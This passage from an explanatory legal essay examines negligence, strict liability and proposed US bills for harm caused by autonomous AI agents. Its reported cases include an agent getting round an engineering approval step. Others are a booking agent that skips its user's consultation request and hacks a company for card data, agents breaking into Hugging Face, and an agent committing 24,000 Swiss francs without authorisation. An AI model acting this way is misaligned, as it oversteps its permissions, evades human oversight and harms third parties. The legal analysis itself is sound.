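Causation could be easier to prove here than in the bakery's case. Alice's request for consultation was only text in a prompt. If Y had built an approval gate into the agent's ordinary code, the agent would have stopped, because Alice was asleep and could not have carelessly clicked "approve". She would then have missed her class. This assumes that the agent could not evade the gate. In a real case that the group discussed, an agent needed the head of engineering's approval to release a software fix. The head of engineering was off work in another time zone, and the agent found a way around the approval step.

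Alice would be judged as a "reasonable non-technical user". She asked for safeguards every time, and a user who had to watch the screen all night would have little use for an assistant. IMDA adds that even if she should have written a better prompt, the failure may not matter, because the agent would probably have ignored that prompt too. The agent's reasoning only partly supports this, because the agent treated her being asleep as a reason for an exception. An instruction to wait even if she was asleep might have worked, and an expert could test that by replaying the run with that instruction added.

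Z could be a defendant as well as a claimant, since the leaked documents were in its care. Its industry-standard security would probably protect it from liability, although the group wondered whether companies will one day have to guard specifically against AI agents that use their systems.

Finally, the type of harm must have been foreseeable. IMDA reports an argument that hacking was an "abnormal and disproportionate escalation" for an assistant that books restaurants. The opposing argument is that only the type of loss needs to be foreseeable, as in American law. A company that deploys a trading agent can foresee that the agent may lose people money, even if nobody expects it to steal from other accounts. Two months after IMDA published the paper, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, so a company that launches a similar agent now would struggle to argue that hacking was unforeseeable.

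### Harm that reasonable care did not prevent

The group accepted that the break-in could happen even if everyone in the scenario took reasonable care. Under negligence law, Z and the other victims would then bear their own losses.

Most of the group thought that contract and negligence law, with some adaptation, could deal with many cases involving agents. The group agreed that claimants would find it slow and expensive to prove what went wrong, but disagreed about how unusual that difficulty is. Some members said courts already manage hard evidence and can divide fault between several parties, while others thought agents were a special case.

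Members also disagreed about losses that nobody could have predicted. Some argued that unpredictability is itself foreseeable, so anyone who builds, deploys or uses an agent accepts the risk. That argument would make it easy to hold Y responsible, but it has no obvious limit and could make Alice liable too. IMDA left the question for further study and suggested considering how clearly each company had disclosed the risks, who benefits from the agent, and whether it was reasonable to rely on the agent. The majority was confident in existing law, but the group included people from OpenAI, Google and Meta, which have an interest in how liability is decided.

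The UK Jurisdiction Taskforce, a group of practitioners and academics, reached a similar position in July 2026 in a non-binding statement on how the private law of England and Wales applies to harm from AI. According to Solicitors Journal, the taskforce found that contract and negligence may cover many cases but need adaptation. It also explained that vicarious liability, which makes employers pay for their employees' wrongs, is difficult to apply to an AI system because the system is not a legal person. An employer may still be liable when a human employee causes harm by using AI at work.

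Solicitors Journal asks what reasonable care can mean for a system whose behaviour the deployer cannot really predict. In many cases a court can answer by looking at what people allowed the agent to do. Nobody had to predict the PocketOS agent's reasoning to see the danger of leaving a token with full permissions within its reach. The objection that the agent was unpredictable is much stronger when the deployer had set sensible limits and the agent got around them.

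### What strict liability removes and what it keeps

Strict liability can take two forms. Product liability requires the claimant to prove a defect, while the rule for dangerous activities requires proof only that the activity caused the harm. Some members of the Singapore group compared agents to the water in *Rylands v Fletcher*, an 1868 English case in which a burst reservoir flooded a neighbouring mine. The reservoir's owner had to pay without proof of negligence. Other members did not want to class agents as dangerous things.

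| | Negligence | Strict liability for a defect | Strict liability for what the agent does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Must the claimant prove carelessness? | Yes | No | No |
| Must the claimant prove a defect? | No | Yes | No |
| What must have caused the loss? | The carelessness | The defect | The agent's action |
| Who pays? | Whoever was careless | Usually the manufacturer | Whomever the law names |

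The last form does more than remove the argument about breach. It also changes the comparison that decides causation, because the court no longer asks what would have happened with proper care. When 10% of payments like the bakery's went astray without an approval gate and 7% with one, the bakery's negligence claim failed at 30%. Suppose also that only 2% go astray when a bookkeeper pays by hand. If the software firm is liable for whatever its agent does, the comparison is with having no agent:

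(10 − 2) ÷ 10 = 80%

On the same facts, the bakery would lose in negligence but win under strict liability. The remaining 20% is payments that a bookkeeper would also have sent to the wrong account, perhaps because a forged web page would have fooled anyone.

Even under strict liability, the claimant must connect the agent to the loss, and needs logs to do so. Z would have to show that the intruder was Alice's agent. This can be hard, since Hugging Face could not say for more than a week whose agents had attacked it. A victim of identity theft would have to show that the thief used data from this leak and not from an earlier one.

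Strict liability also leaves open who should pay. The group considered letting a claimant sue any of several named companies, such as the model's developer, Y or a deployer, which would then divide the damages according to how much control each had. Alternatively, the law could name one company to pay first and recover from the others. Either way, the victim would avoid the technical argument, but the companies would still have it among themselves. The legislature would also have to choose which companies to name.

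Some members feared that strict liability would expose companies to unlimited claims, because an agent's errors can spread widely. They also objected that careful and careless companies would be equally liable, and that users would have less reason to take care. Other members replied that a company that knowingly releases an unpredictable agent should be liable even if it acted responsibly. The worry about unlimited claims is more serious than the objection about careful companies, which seems overstated because a safer agent causes fewer losses and so costs its maker less.

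The group discussed narrower versions, such as a cap on damages, a rule for high-risk uses only, or a rule for agents sold to consumers, which would exclude the bakery. Another version would limit liability by the number of steps between the agent and the victim. With a limit of one step, Z could presumably recover, but the people whose data leaked from Z's servers could not.

### How broadly to define the danger

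Abungu (2026), in *Foreseeing the Unforeseeable*, proposes a smaller change, for American negligence law. In some states, including New York, a judge may dismiss a case at the duty stage unless detailed facts show that the harm was foreseeable. A developer can use this to argue that nobody could have predicted the agent's exact mistake. Abungu would have judges treat one broad category as foreseeable: any personal injury that results from the misuse, malfunction or misalignment of the developer's autonomous agent. (A misaligned agent pursues something other than what people intended.)

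Suppose a hospital's scheduling agent wrongly moves a heart patient down the surgery list, and the patient dies. The family would not have to show that the developer could have predicted the error. Abungu justifies this by arguing that agents are opaque and unpredictable partly because developers chose performance over designs that are easier to understand, so developers should not benefit in court from that unpredictability.

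Abungu discusses an objection by the legal scholars Dilan Esper and Gregory Keating to imposing a duty without regard to foreseeability. They argue that such a duty is unlikely to make anyone more careful, because people cannot take precautions against what they cannot foresee. Abungu answers that foreseeability would still matter when the jury considers breach and proximate cause, and that the change might encourage more transparent designs. This is a good answer to the charge of unlimited liability. But the proposal does not make but-for causation easier to prove, and it covers only personal injury, so it would exclude the financial losses in the Singapore case.

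### Using the log to assign responsibility

Yao (2026), in *Acting with AI*, would have courts look in the log for the point where an agent departed from its authorised task. A court would ask four questions about the harmful step:

1. Did a person set an overall goal?
2. Does a chain of recorded steps connect that goal to the harmful step?
3. Was the step within the agent's permissions?
4. Did the agent take a high-risk step, such as one that is irreversible or affects other people, without confirmation?

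In Alice's case the answers are probably yes, yes, no and yes. The agent broke in to get the card details for the booking, so it used an unauthorised method to carry out an authorised task. Yao compares such a user to somebody who hires an independent contractor and is generally not liable for the contractor's methods. Responsibility would fall on the developer or deployer that gave the agent so much freedom. If the agent had abandoned the booking for a new goal of its own, Yao would hold the developer strictly liable for a defective design.

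Yao applies the same test to a real incident that the *New York Times* reported in March 2026. Sebastian Heyneman asked an agent to arrange a speaking slot, or at least some meetings, at the World Economic Forum in Davos. While he slept, the agent agreed to a sponsorship costing 24,000 Swiss francs. Heyneman had authorised it to seek access to Davos, but he had not authorised the payment. A spending cap or approval gate could have stopped it.

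The comparison with contractors better explains why Alice should not have to pay than why the developer should. Someone harmed by a human contractor can sue the contractor, but nobody can sue an AI agent.

Yao acknowledges that the company most likely to be sued usually controls the log. Yao would therefore treat a missing or selective log as evidence of defective design, which could shift the burden of proof to that company. This goes further than *Haft*, where the family first had to present facts strongly suggesting that a lifeguard would have prevented the deaths. Yao's proposal works only if the court can tell that the log is incomplete. At OpenAI, the outside investigators discovered how much was missing because they had an independent list of messages to check against.

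### Whose intention counts

Some claims require proof that somebody acted knowingly or intentionally, and an autonomous agent makes that difficult. In *Quoine v B2C2* (2020), which IMDA discusses, a technical failure led trading programs to exchange cryptocurrency at about 250 times the market rate. Most of the Singapore judges decided whether one side had known of the mistake by looking at what its programmer knew when writing the program. That approach suits software that follows fixed rules much better than it suits a language model, because no programmer wrote the rule that led Alice's agent to attack Z.

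Daniel Gervais and John Nay propose another approach in a Stanford white paper, which Lee, Ryan and colleagues (2026) summarise for a law firm in *When Your AI Agent Acts on Its Own*. Gervais and Nay call an AI system a "phantom agent" because its actions have legal effects although it has no legal status. Courts already attribute employees' intentions to companies. On this view, a court could similarly treat an agent's conduct as intentional and attribute it to the people or companies behind it. Gervais and Nay would consider five factors: how far the agent went beyond its instructions, whether it persisted past obstacles, whether its design encouraged people to rely on it, how opaque it is, and where it was used.

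The first two factors clearly describe Alice's agent. The proposal could also matter in LASST's lawsuit against OpenAI, where the computer-crime claim requires knowledge. However, no court has adopted the five factors as a test. They describe the agent and its use but don't establish whether the developer, the deployer or the user should be held responsible. A court could find that the break-in was intentional and still not know whether to hold Y or the model's developer responsible.

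### Proposals in Washington

The Trump administration prefers existing liability law to new rules. Stanciuc (2026), in *Trump's AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear*, quotes Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent telling Congress that safety is best guaranteed if "the creators are liable for what they build and generate". Taken literally, his statement describes strict liability, but existing American law usually requires a claimant to prove carelessness or a defect.

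Gabriel Weil, a law professor at the University of Houston, warns that an agent could do something that would be a crime for a human, "and yet no one could be liable under current law". This could happen in Alice's case because the agent is not a legal person, neither Alice nor Y intended a break-in, and a negligence claim fails if everyone took reasonable care. California's bar on blaming the AI would not close this gap, because it does not supply the missing proof. The gap is narrower when people ignored warnings, as OpenAI's staff arguably did. According to Abungu, Weil also wants courts to hold developers liable whenever the general risk was foreseeable. That would help only claimants who can prove a breach.

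Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Chris Murphy, a Democrat, propose to amend the main federal computer-crime statute through the AI Agent Accountability Act. According to a Taiwanese news report, *美國參議員推AI Agent責任法案 防範惡意自動化攻擊* (葉, 2026), a developer would face civil and criminal liability if it knew or should have known that its agent could hack, and failed to take reasonable measures to prevent this. An operator would be liable if it knew that its agent would recklessly cause damage by hacking. For developers, the bill would replace the difficult question of who knew about a particular break-in with the question of whether the developer took reasonable care. Z would therefore get no compensation under the bill from a developer that had been careful, and the bill would not apply to a misdirected payment.

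The Clear Liability for Artificial Intelligence Misconduct (CLAIM) Act, proposed by Representative Lori Trahan, a Democrat, would go further and make developers liable for harm even if they took reasonable care, Stanciuc reports. Wu (2026), in *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*, adds that it would help third parties, such as Z, to sue. The Act would close much of the gap that Weil describes, but the developer might pay for a loss that a deployer could have prevented more cheaply, for example by giving the agent fewer permissions.

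An earlier bill, the AI LEAD Act of 2025, addresses the two problems of proof that remain under strict liability. Barnes & Thornburg's *New Federal Legislation Proposes Product Liability Standards for AI Systems* explains that claimants could use circumstantial evidence to show a defect if such defects ordinarily cause that kind of harm. Similar reasoning let the St. John case against Toyota go to trial. The bill would also allow a deployer to "stand in for a developer" as the defendant, according to the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Section by Section AI LEAD Act*. Victims could then sue the company they can find, although a small deployer might have to pay for harm caused by a model it did not build.

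The model bill *Holding AI Companies Accountable for Catastrophic Harm* (2026), from the campaign group Future of Life Institute, limits strict liability to disasters caused by the most powerful models, such as mass casualties from a bioweapon. This avoids exposing makers of booking assistants to unlimited claims, but it does not help people with ordinary losses.

None of these proposals was law in early December 2026. Graham (2026), in *AI firms should be held liable for their models’ actions, lawmakers say*, wrote on 1 October that Hawley and Murphy had introduced their bill, but Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for ‘rogue’ AI agents* (2026) called it "upcoming" the same day. The Roll Call article also noted that Hawley's position put him at odds with much of his party. Trahan published only a discussion draft on 7 October, according to her news release, carried by Targeted News Service.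 Press coverage mentions no vote on the bill or the draft.

Senate negotiators were also working on a broader draft in September. Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, reports that the draft would impose a duty of care on AI companies and override state AI laws. Depending on its wording, it could displace California's section 1714.46. Sponsors will have to reintroduce any bill that has not passed when the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027.
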